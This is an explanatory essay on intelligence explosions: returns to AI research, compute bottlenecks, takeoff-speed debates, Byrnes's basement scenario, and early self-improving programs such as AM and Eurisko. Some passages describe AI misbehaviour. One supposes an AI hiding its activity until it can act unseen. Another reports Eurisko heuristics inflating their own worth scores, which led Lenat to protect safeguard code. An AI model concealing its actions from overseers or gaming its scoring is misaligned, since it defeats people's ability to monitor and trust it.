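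In the bottom row of the table, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about twenty months. No physical process can double infinitely many times, so the formula must fail at some point.

One reason is that a fixed stock of chips can hold only a finite number of different programs, so one must be the best, and r has to fall to zero as software approaches it. Eth and Davidson think this limit could be very far above human ability, since humans are just the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science. They estimate very roughly that a brain performs 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood. By early 2025, the largest AI training runs had used nearly a hundred times as many, and the resulting models still learned less efficiently than people. If the estimate for the brain is anywhere near right, there is plenty of room for better software.

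Training a new frontier model can also take months, however quickly somebody thought of the improvements in it. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes nine tenths as long as the one before, all the runs together will never take more than twenty months, however many there are. But less of each gain would then go into making the model more capable.

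*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) focuses on how long each trip around the loop takes. It concludes from a mathematical analysis that growth that becomes infinite at a definite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. For example, suppose every generation takes three months, and the improvements are twofold, then threefold, then fourfold, and so on. After two years, the eighth generation is more than 300,000 times as capable as the original, but capability remains finite at every later date.

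In practice, the number of doublings that happen before something limits progress matters much more than whether the curve has a vertical asymptote. The most likely limit is a shortage of chips.

### The experimental compute bottleneck

An idea for a better training method can look excellent on paper and still fail when tested, and testing it takes computing power. This is separate from the computing power that runs the AI researchers themselves. If a company has a fixed amount available for testing, having ten times as many AI researchers might mostly lengthen the wait to run experiments.

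A standard formula from economics combines research labour L and experimental compute E into research effort:

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Both inputs start at 1, so R does too. The parameter ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is 1, they are interchangeable. As ρ approaches zero, each doubling of labour raises R by 41%, and R can grow without limit. When ρ is negative, each input can become a bottleneck. If only labour L grows, L^ρ then approaches zero, and R can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ).

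If ρ is −1, unlimited labour therefore only doubles research output, and ten times the labour gives 1.8 times the output. If ρ is −0.25, the ceiling is sixteenfold, but output approaches it much more slowly: ten times the labour gives 2.7 times the output, and a thousand times gives 8.3. Duplicated work lowers these gains further. With λ at 0.6, sixteen times the research effort makes software improve about five times as fast, and the pace then falls as ideas get harder to find. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a speed-up in software progress of about thirtyfold from unlimited superintelligent labour when ρ is −0.2. So a bottleneck of this kind rules out endless acceleration but can still allow a large burst of progress.

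The formula also implies that, with ρ at −1, unlimited chips would only double the output of the existing staff. For an AI laboratory in 2012, this would mean that all the growth in computing power since then could at most have doubled what its staff achieved. It seems more likely that ρ and the weights change as researchers adapt to the resources they have. If so, a value of ρ that fits small changes may be a poor guide to what a million extra AI researchers could do.

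Those researchers could also get more out of each experiment. Eth and Davidson suggest the researchers would catch design errors before a run starts, stop a run as soon as its result is clear, and rely more on small tests. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale.

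Experiments of a given size may stop being worth running as the best models grow. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model, better software doesn't speed up research much, because developers also use it to make the best model bigger, and the number of near-frontier experiments they can run stays the same.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tested both possibilities on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, that suggests one can readily replace the other. The paper measured this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Labour can make up for scarce computing power if σ is above one, but eventually can't if σ is below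 one.

They estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they counted raw computing power, and at −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when they counted near-frontier experiments instead. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. An explosion is plausible under the first result, but under the second it would require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. In that case, a constant human staff could have produced an explosion without AI.

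These estimates rest on only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio matters little if the real one stayed constant, but a changing ratio could badly distort the second result in particular. The data are not enough to determine which version is right.

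### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, then in the model r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated r this way for several fields, usually measuring effort by the number of researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects later estimates by Ho and Whitfill and by Davidson and Houlden, and adds a new one for the computing power needed to run a model.

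| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Epoch AI |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above 1. Several of the estimates are for how efficiently AI systems can be trained, whereas the number of AI researchers that can run on a fixed stock of chips depends on how efficiently they run. OpenAI found that the two kinds of efficiency improved at similar rates in image recognition, doubling every 16 months for training and every 15 months for running.

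Eth and Davidson first raised the historical figures to a best guess of 1 to 4, because measures of efficiency leave out other improvements, such as better harnesses and entirely new abilities. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had rapidly growing computing power, which researchers with fixed hardware would lack. They put the chance of an explosion with fixed hardware at 30% to 60%, provided that AI can do all the research and people don't intervene.

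The figures in *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, an online essay, show the size of that cut. The essay estimates that algorithms improve three- to fourfold a year while computing power grows fourfold. It starts from a yearly doubling of labour, before allowing for duplicated work. If labour caused all of a 3.5-fold improvement, r is 1.8. But if labour and computing power contribute equally, in the sense of the formula above with ρ near zero, the return to labour alone is only 0.6. The same history therefore implies that progress would either accelerate or fizzle out, depending on how much of the past improvement came from computing power. Better measurements of past progress won't settle this unless they also separate the effects of labour and computing power.

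Tadepalli mainly objects that the standard model treats quality as if it were quantity. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore distinguishes efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks it can perform at all. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI becomes very efficient but people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, the speed of those people limits progress. If AI takes on more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to do more work, and the supply of automated labour doesn't grow.

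Tadepalli finds that AI became about 2.5 times as efficient to run each year while research staff grew by a factor of about 2.4, which gives the efficiency return of 1.07. The estimated capability return is much higher, at 3.45, but its range is 0.60 to 8.22. That estimate relies on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's test set, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. This assumes that longer tasks are always harder for AI, which is doubtful for research. Choosing a good research question might take an expert an hour but be harder for an AI than programming that would take the expert a week.

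In 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out experimental compute. More usefully, the outcome depends mainly on how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. AI companies could probably narrow the uncertainty about this rate considerably by publishing figures they already have.

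### Is the loop strong enough yet?

All these estimates of r assume that much or all of AI research is automated. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more staff or chips. They multiply three quantities: how much software improves when research effort rises, how much a model's capability improves when software does, and how much research effort rises when capability does. The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

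They set the first at 1, on the grounds that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly triple each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests into one. Historically, doubling the computing power used in training has added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research output, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

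Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster at all. By 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

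This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. One estimate in their survey is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If nothing else in the calculation changes, that lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop is already strong enough. Another estimate, of 2.5-fold growth, raises the threshold to about 18%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and recent points have probably added more than early ones did. Cunningham and colleagues say that the figure appears to be rising and that they can't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

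Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may later fall back below it. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes free, the total cost only halves. Some parts of the software also have little room for improvement. For example, a routine that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical top speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly exhausts the gains it is good at finding, and growth then slows until there is progress elsewhere.

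They also think an acceleration could be confined to work whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. AI might then become far better at making AI more efficient without becoming much better at biology or business. They say a discovery could extend the acceleration to other fields, and give the example of an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning after release. Such an algorithm would be very close to a seed AI in the discovery sense. It would also ease the bottleneck in experiments, because a system that learns more from each experiment needs fewer of them.

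In practice, companies do not keep their hardware fixed. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and this second loop could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. The hardware loop is slower because it needs factories, power stations and permission to build. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors wrote that they did not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

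## Would it arrive as one small program or by gradual build-up?

An acceleration in AI could start with one identifiable program or build up gradually. In the first case, a small team might run a new learning algorithm that can master any subject from a few books, and a month later it might do better AI research than anyone alive. Historians could then date the invention of seed AI to the week of that run. In the second case, models from several companies might do a tenth of the work of improving AI one year, a third of it the next and most of it two years after that, with each gain coming from hundreds of small changes. Seed AI would then take years to arrive, and any single date for it would be arbitrary.

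People usually argue about this in terms of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human research ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is called fast or slow depending on how long it lasts, but even a slow one may take only a few years. Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* adds that if you plot both kinds on one graph, the slow curve is higher at every point, because in a slow takeoff weaker AI has already had large effects by the time the fast curve begins to rise.

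### Deep insights or accumulated knowledge

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the question on Overcoming Bias, a blog where both then wrote. The book of their posts begins with Hanson's thought experiment about toolmakers. Companies use tools to improve other tools, so a better lathe can make a better drill, which then helps make a better lathe. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which claims to have found a small set of tools that improve each other so well that it can work in private for some years and then take over most of the world's industries. He thought investors should doubt this claim because toolmakers get most of their improvements from one another, so the gains spread and no firm gets far ahead. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the computer mouse in the 1960s and deliberately used its own tools to build better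 ones. Other people took up the laboratory's ideas, but it never gained a large lead over others.

Yudkowsky thought an AI could succeed where UberTool would fail, because it could improve the intelligence that does the improving. He expected a few deep insights into how minds work to matter most, and he thought an AI built on them could become far more capable than everyone else within weeks or even hours. One project would pull ahead while the rest of the world stayed much the same. As evidence, he relied heavily on the gap in ability between chimpanzees and people, whose brains follow nearly the same plan.

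Hanson thought that intelligence is largely a matter of knowing many things. He sympathised with Cyc, the project Lenat started after Eurisko, in which staff typed in common-sense knowledge by hand. Lenat had concluded that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. If that is right, a team with a brilliant new design still starts far behind, because it has to acquire the knowledge its rivals already have.

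Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how easily AI projects could share what their AIs had learned. Hanson expected that if one company's AI learned chemistry, another company could buy that skill and add it to its own AI, so projects that traded would beat projects that worked alone. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard between AIs of different designs, much as nobody can copy a chemist's training into a lawyer's head.

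Hall, the engineer who doubted that AGI implies unlimited self-improvement, reached a view close to Hanson's. According to The Daily Omnivore's *Recursive Self-improvement*, he argued that a young AI would do better to specialise in whatever it does best and buy everything else than to work alone. An AI that is good at designing antibiotics, for example, would get better chips by selling antibiotics than by designing its own, because the chip industry keeps improving and would probably still be ahead when the AI finished. Hall also called many stories of an overnight takeoff circular, because they give the AI superhuman abilities at the start and then use those abilities to explain how it became superhuman.

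An entry on *Human-AGI Integration and Trade* replies that AIs would eventually absorb all human technology and trade only among themselves, so Hall's market would be temporary. Hall's argument also works better for chips and electricity than for learning algorithms, because an AI that already has the best learning algorithm in the world has nobody to buy a better one from. If its speciality is AI research, specialising and improving itself are the same activity.

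In his 2007 paper, Hall gave another reason to expect a slower takeoff. He thought unlimited self-improvement would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, because individuals get stuck in their own ways of thinking while science as a whole does not. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. But programming is one of the things language models do best, which removes part of his case for a slower takeoff.

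### Slightly worse AI comes first

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded copies of human brains. Machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading, and Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over as the leading advocate of gradual build-up.

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. The earlier AI would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the later one would. Whoever builds the later one would therefore have strong rivals, and everyone else would have had some warning.

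Christiano turned this into a prediction that the world economy will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% growth a year, doubling takes about 23 years. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year, so he was predicting an unprecedented economic upheaval, followed by a larger one.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a transcript in which Yudkowsky answers the essay passage by passage. He first objects to the claim that a slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner. He argues that this is true only if superintelligence arrives on the same date either way, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to be further from today.

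Yudkowsky accepted the main argument's premise that there will always be a slightly worse AI first, but denied that it must have nearly the same effects. He pointed out that the Chicago pile, the first nuclear reactor, was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became so, yet produced no useful power. Similarly, an AI project with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, contained little technology that was new at the time, yet it broke the trend of progress in computer Go. Yudkowsky also asked which earlier paper had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and led to a currency with a tenth of its transactions, implying that there was none.

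An AI's surroundings can also cause jumps. An AI that cut the time to design a vaccine from a day to an hour would barely change when patients received it, because approval takes much longer than design. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything, and then act. For such reasons, Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on its usual path until very shortly before the end. Christiano's test is therefore a poor test of AI progress itself, because regulators and slow customers could hold the economy back for years while the technology improved quite smoothly.

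Chimpanzees are the harder case for Christiano, because they have most of the human brain's machinery but have developed nothing close to a proportionate share of human technology. He replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. Traits that nobody is optimising often change abruptly, he argued, but AI companies will optimise directly for usefulness, so it should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky thought this assumed the conclusion. He argued that a small number of genes turned a chimpanzee-like ancestor into an animal that could do nuclear physics, so small changes to some kinds of mind can add a great deal of ability. Companies might find shallower but useful systems first, but he saw no guarantee that they would.

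Christiano's reply explains why steady investment smooths out progress on anything a company can measure and sell, but it can't show that the last missing ingredient will be minor. He and Yudkowsky found few near-term predictions on which they disagreed enough to bet. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. That result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is weak evidence on a question this large.

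### Byrnes's brain in a basement

By 2025 most people working on AI safety expected language models to develop gradually into superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) defended the older view that a small group's system would go from unimpressive to superintelligent almost without warning. His argument starts from his research on how the brain learns and what that implies for the safety of AI that works in a similar way.

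The human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units. Byrnes thinks it is more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns vision, language and everything else from experience. Even if he is wrong about the cortex, the design of the whole brain has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also has to specify the rest of the body. Little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, and the same human design that lived on the savannah went on to invent farming and computers. So a fairly simple recipe for general intelligence exists. Researchers have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, but none has produced a program that does what the cortex does.

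Byrnes's second premise is that language models do not contain this recipe and never will, however much their developers add to them. He does not defend the premise at length, and whether language models lack something essential is a separate dispute. His main reason is that they get most of their power by imitating human text, which quickly brings them up to existing knowledge but leaves it unclear how they would go much further. By contrast, deaf children in Nicaragua invented a grammatical language without having one around them.

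He then guesses that an AI using the missing algorithm could match a person's ability and speed on something like a single gaming graphics card, and that training it from scratch would take a thousandth of the computing power used to train the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²². At $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ operations, a price given in the comments on his post, training would cost roughly $13,000.

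The last premise is that little work separates the first impressive version from superintelligence. Byrnes puts it at between zero and thirty person-years, while the scenario *AI 2027* implies millions. An algorithm that doesn't imitate people has to start from nothing, as AlphaZero did in chess, so nearly all the difficulty lies in making it any good at all. Once it can reach the human level, more training and a few adjustments should take it further. Its developers could also give it more neurons, run it faster and copy it. Byrnes argues that anyone who expects a gradual takeoff has to name something that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of anything. If developers got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would make much more sense once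 somebody understood how the brain works in outline.

Byrnes concludes that the whole step would take two years at most. It might happen within one training run, which he thinks would last a couple of weeks. In terms of Bostrom's ratio, takeoff would be fast because recalcitrance is low, without any unusual rise in research effort. His conclusion therefore doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. He thinks that by the time the AI can do excellent AI research, it will be nearly as good at everything else, so improving itself would only shorten the last part of the process. His algorithm would be a seed AI in the discovery sense before it became one in Yudkowsky's sense.

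He argues that such an algorithm could have gone undiscovered despite its value, just as nobody put wheels on suitcases for a very long time. The Riemann hypothesis may also have a short proof, even though there has been a million-dollar prize for proving it for decades.

### The objections

The most detailed replies to Byrnes came from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He expects people to find a poor version of the new algorithm first. It might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain to match top experts, though it would already beat them at some tasks. Only a company with a large cluster could then make it work well, and he expects more than a year to pass before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. This inefficient early period would be the bottleneck that Byrnes could not think of. Greenblatt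 adds that the core of a modern language model would fit into a thirty-page guide, yet it took researchers many years to develop.

He also interprets the Go example differently. He estimates from DeepMind's published results that going from a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one took perhaps 30 to 300 times as much computing power. A basement team might need years to get that much more. A company that had been testing the algorithm on a small part of a large data centre could supply it almost at once. Greenblatt's figures are therefore stronger evidence against a small team making a sudden jump than against a sudden jump happening at all.

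Another commenter appealed to evolution, which works by small steps that each have to be useful. If the brain's algorithm contains twenty innovations, each should have helped a little by itself, and AI researchers might find them one at a time over many years. A third replied that inventors developed the steam engine gradually, but people who take one apart and copy its pieces may get nothing to move until they add the last one. Byrnes replies that a brain-like AI will work badly before it works well, but no one will notice it until it surpasses language models, and he thinks it will be nearly finished by then.

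Greenblatt suggested that developers would combine an early version with imitation of human text, which would make it useful sooner and smooth the takeoff. Byrnes doubts that this would help. In his example, Alice hears Bob make a puzzling remark and asks him what he means. A module that made her repeat the remark in similar situations would interfere with her understanding it. Greenblatt answered that people learn a lot from others without noticing, and that language models trained on miscellaneous code become better at many other tasks. Developers will certainly try the combination, since the text and the models already exist, so Byrnes's position depends on it failing or at least adding little.

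His hardware estimate is the easiest part to doubt. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing one byte for each would take about three thousand times the memory of a top gaming card, so his figure holds only if a program can do the same job with far fewer numbers. His training figure is also a fiftieth of Eth and Davidson's very rough estimate of what a brain computes between birth and adulthood. But even if he is wrong by a factor of a hundred, training still costs little more than a million dollars, which thousands of organisations can afford.

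Greenblatt put the chance of the full basement scenario at about 3%. In it, a team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group builds powerful AI. He gave about a 10% chance to a sudden jump from any source, worth at least two years of ordinary progress, before AI can do all AI research. People often conflate the two, but a sudden discovery can still be expensive, and in that case it will probably happen at a large company.

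### What language models have shown so far

Progress since 2018 looks mostly gradual. Companies improved language models through ever larger training runs and many changes to data and methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly caught up with each other within months. Greenblatt thinks the enormous investment in AI favors a slower takeoff, but only by about two to one, because the gradual view predicted it and Yudkowsky's did not. The Olympiad result is equally strong evidence in the other direction.

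Each side of the 2008 debate was partly right about whether AI would depend more on insight or on accumulated content. Language models need an enormous stock of human knowledge, as Hanson would have expected. But they absorb it from text through a fairly simple and general learning method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind than the hand-entry done by Cyc's staff. Hanson's prediction about sharing also holds only partly, because the leading firms keep much of their work secret, yet none has pulled far ahead.

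Several rivals to the transformer, the network design behind most language models, perform about as well but not much better. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* took this as a sign that the gains come from scale and that there is no better algorithm to find. Another pointed out that the similar performance could equally reflect a limit of the whole approach, which a different approach would not share. The evidence fits both readings. Byrnes, who wrote the post, has since studied how language models became more efficient and stands by it. He argues that the popular account of a long series of small algorithmic gains is somewhat misleading and, where accurate, reflects the models' dependence on huge amounts of data and computing power.

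The record of language models is good evidence about language models but only modest evidence about an algorithm nobody has found, just as steady progress in steamships was poor evidence about how quickly aircraft would improve. Christiano's four-year doubling has not happened yet, so his account's most important prediction is also untested. Both accounts could come true, one after the other. Language models might gradually take over AI research and then find the low-compute algorithm themselves. Byrnes doubts that they will contribute more than other helpful research tools have, but if he is wrong, the sudden step could still follow a long, visible build-up.

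### What depends on the answer

A gradual build-up gives governments years to see AI changing the economy and to learn from smaller accidents. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. One reason is that researchers can then study systems like the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky doubts that people would use the time well, and pointed to how slowly regulators moved during the Covid pandemic. Byrnes expects hardly any such time. He thinks the algorithm will stay an obscure research topic until two years or less before superintelligence, so safety work on it has to begin while it still seems irrelevant.

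The answer also affects how many people could build a seed AI. If it needs a data centre that costs billions, only a few companies and governments could build one, and inspectors could find the buildings. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people around the world could do it. If so, monitoring data centres would be only slightly useful, and limits on chips might even encourage people to look for algorithms that need fewer chips.

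Proposals to slow AI down by agreement are based on the gradual view. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* and the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, both assume a visible frontier and a known set of companies on it. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for the others. If Byrnes is right, none of these measures would reach a few researchers who test toy models, publish their results, and may not think they are near any frontier. He finds only one kind of deliberate slowdown plausible, in which one group with a long lead and excellent secrecy uses that lead for testing, and he expects this to gain months at best.

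Amodei's first proposal could still work in the intermediate case, where the discovery is sudden but needs a large cluster. Evaluators already working inside the company might notice the discovery before the public does, provided they watch small experiments as well as the largest models.

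## What did self-improving programs achieve before language models?

Small groups have been writing self-improving programs since the 1970s, and most ran on one or a few computers. If a modest seed can grow into something far more capable, the programs' results should show some sign of it. The best-known early programs are AM and Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford.

### AM

AM (Lenat, 1976) was a program that did elementary mathematical research. It started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and the union of two sets, but no knowledge of numbers or proof. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots, most of them blank at first, for its definition, examples, generalisations, worth and so on. AM also had 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It used some to suggest which blank to work on next, some to fill it in, and others to judge whether the result was interesting.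 It put the suggested tasks on an agenda, with reasons for doing each one, and repeatedly carried out the task with the best reasons.

AM reached prime numbers by applying a series of heuristics. It looked for examples of equal sets and found very few. One heuristic was to loosen any test that almost nothing passes, so AM loosened equality to "has the same length as", a forerunner of the idea of number. Once it had multiplication, it applied another heuristic, which was to examine the inverse of any interesting operation, and got divisors. A third heuristic was to examine extreme cases. This led AM to the primes, which are the numbers above 1 with the fewest divisors, and it also proposed studying numbers with unusually many.

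AM conjectured that every number factorises into primes in only one way. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* reports that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems in an hour. But AM found no mathematics new to the world entirely on its own, and it eventually stopped finding much of interest.

### Why AM worked and then ran dry

Lenat first thought that AM had stalled because its heuristics didn't suit the new fields it had reached, so he set out to build a program that could also discover heuristics. The obvious method was to apply AM's heuristics to each other, as they had been applied to mathematical concepts, but the results were repeatedly terrible. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown attributed both AM's success and this failure to the way the programs represented ideas.

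AM defined each concept with a short piece of code in LISP, a programming language closely related to mathematics. The code for "set of sets", for example, checked that something was a set and that each of its members was a set. AM created new concepts by making small changes to such code. Changing "set" to "list" gives "list of lists", which is also a sensible concept. Lenat concluded in *EURISKO* (1983) that AM had really been exploring small LISP programs, and its success now looked "much more like a fluke".

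As AM built new concepts out of old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to code that long rarely produce anything useful. Heuristics had this problem from the start, because many had conditions or actions more than a page long. Lenat split each heuristic into dozens of small slots, such as a quick test of relevance and a slower, more careful one. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce good heuristics. So much of AM's apparent talent for discovery came from a notation people had designed.

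### Eurisko

This work produced Eurisko, a program that stored heuristics in the same kind of record as everything else, so any heuristic could alter any other. Each record had a worth from 0 to 1,000, which rose or fell with the record's usefulness.

One of Eurisko's heuristics was to generalise anything that often succeeds. Another heuristic, H12, had often succeeded, so Eurisko generalised it by changing an "and" to an "or" in its quick relevance test. The new version passed this test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against ever replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these were likely to be too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and recorded how well it did, and two survived in some form.

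Eurisko had thus become slightly better at improving heuristics, which is recursive self-improvement on a tiny scale. It did not get much further in mathematics. In about 500 hours it examined a thousand new concepts and rated 200 interesting, including 11 useful heuristics. None was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Eurisko also occasionally sped up its own code by substituting a faster equality test, although most such changes were useless or caused errors. Lenat had stored the main control loop as editable records so that Eurisko could redesign it, but every attempt produced bugs, which he attributed partly to the program's limited programming knowledge.

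Some heuristics exploited the scoring system. One reached a worth of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. The heuristics could have altered any safeguard too, so Lenat prevented them from modifying a small part of the code.

Eurisko had its greatest success in a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Each ship has about 50 adjustable features, and the rules run to more than a hundred pages. Lenat entered the game by hand as 146 records and supplied a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules for the next round. For example, it lowered its rating of the worth of energy guns from 500 to 100 as it became clear that ships could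 carry enough armour to withstand them. The journalist George Johnson compared this process to natural selection.

Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. Nearly every other entrant brought about twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. In the first exchange of fire in a typical battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships and its opponent about 5, which left Eurisko ahead by 81 ships to 15. It won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet made up mostly of fast, unarmoured ships.

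Many of Eurisko's winning ideas were loopholes in the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat accepted that little of this applied to real warships.

### How much of it was Lenat?

After about every twelve hours of running time, Lenat reviewed Eurisko's results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He roughly estimated that he deserved 60% of the credit for the tournament win and Eurisko 40%, and he thought neither could have won alone. Running Eurisko without his corrections would have been a better test of what it could do.

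Lenat's influence on AM is harder to trace. He had worried that its heuristics might seem sensible only because they encoded mathematics people already knew, although he strongly believed they did not. In a 1984 critique, Graeme Ritchie and F. K. Hanna argued that the published accounts of AM did not match the program well enough for readers to tell where its discoveries had come from. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich granted that AM had shown interesting and novel behaviour, but called it a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. He credited Lenat with returning to AM's problems, which he thought was unusual in AI research.

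AM and Eurisko are therefore decent evidence that a person and a program can discover more together than either could separately, but much weaker evidence that a program can improve itself without a person guiding it.

### The Gödel machine

Eurisko changed itself first and tested afterwards whether the change had helped. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the opposite in *Gödel Machines*, which describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

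The program starts with an ordinary problem solver and a utility function that scores outcomes. It also has axioms that describe the computer, the program's own code, and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. A proof searcher uses these axioms to generate pairs, each with a second program that would rewrite the code and a proof that running this second program would raise expected utility.

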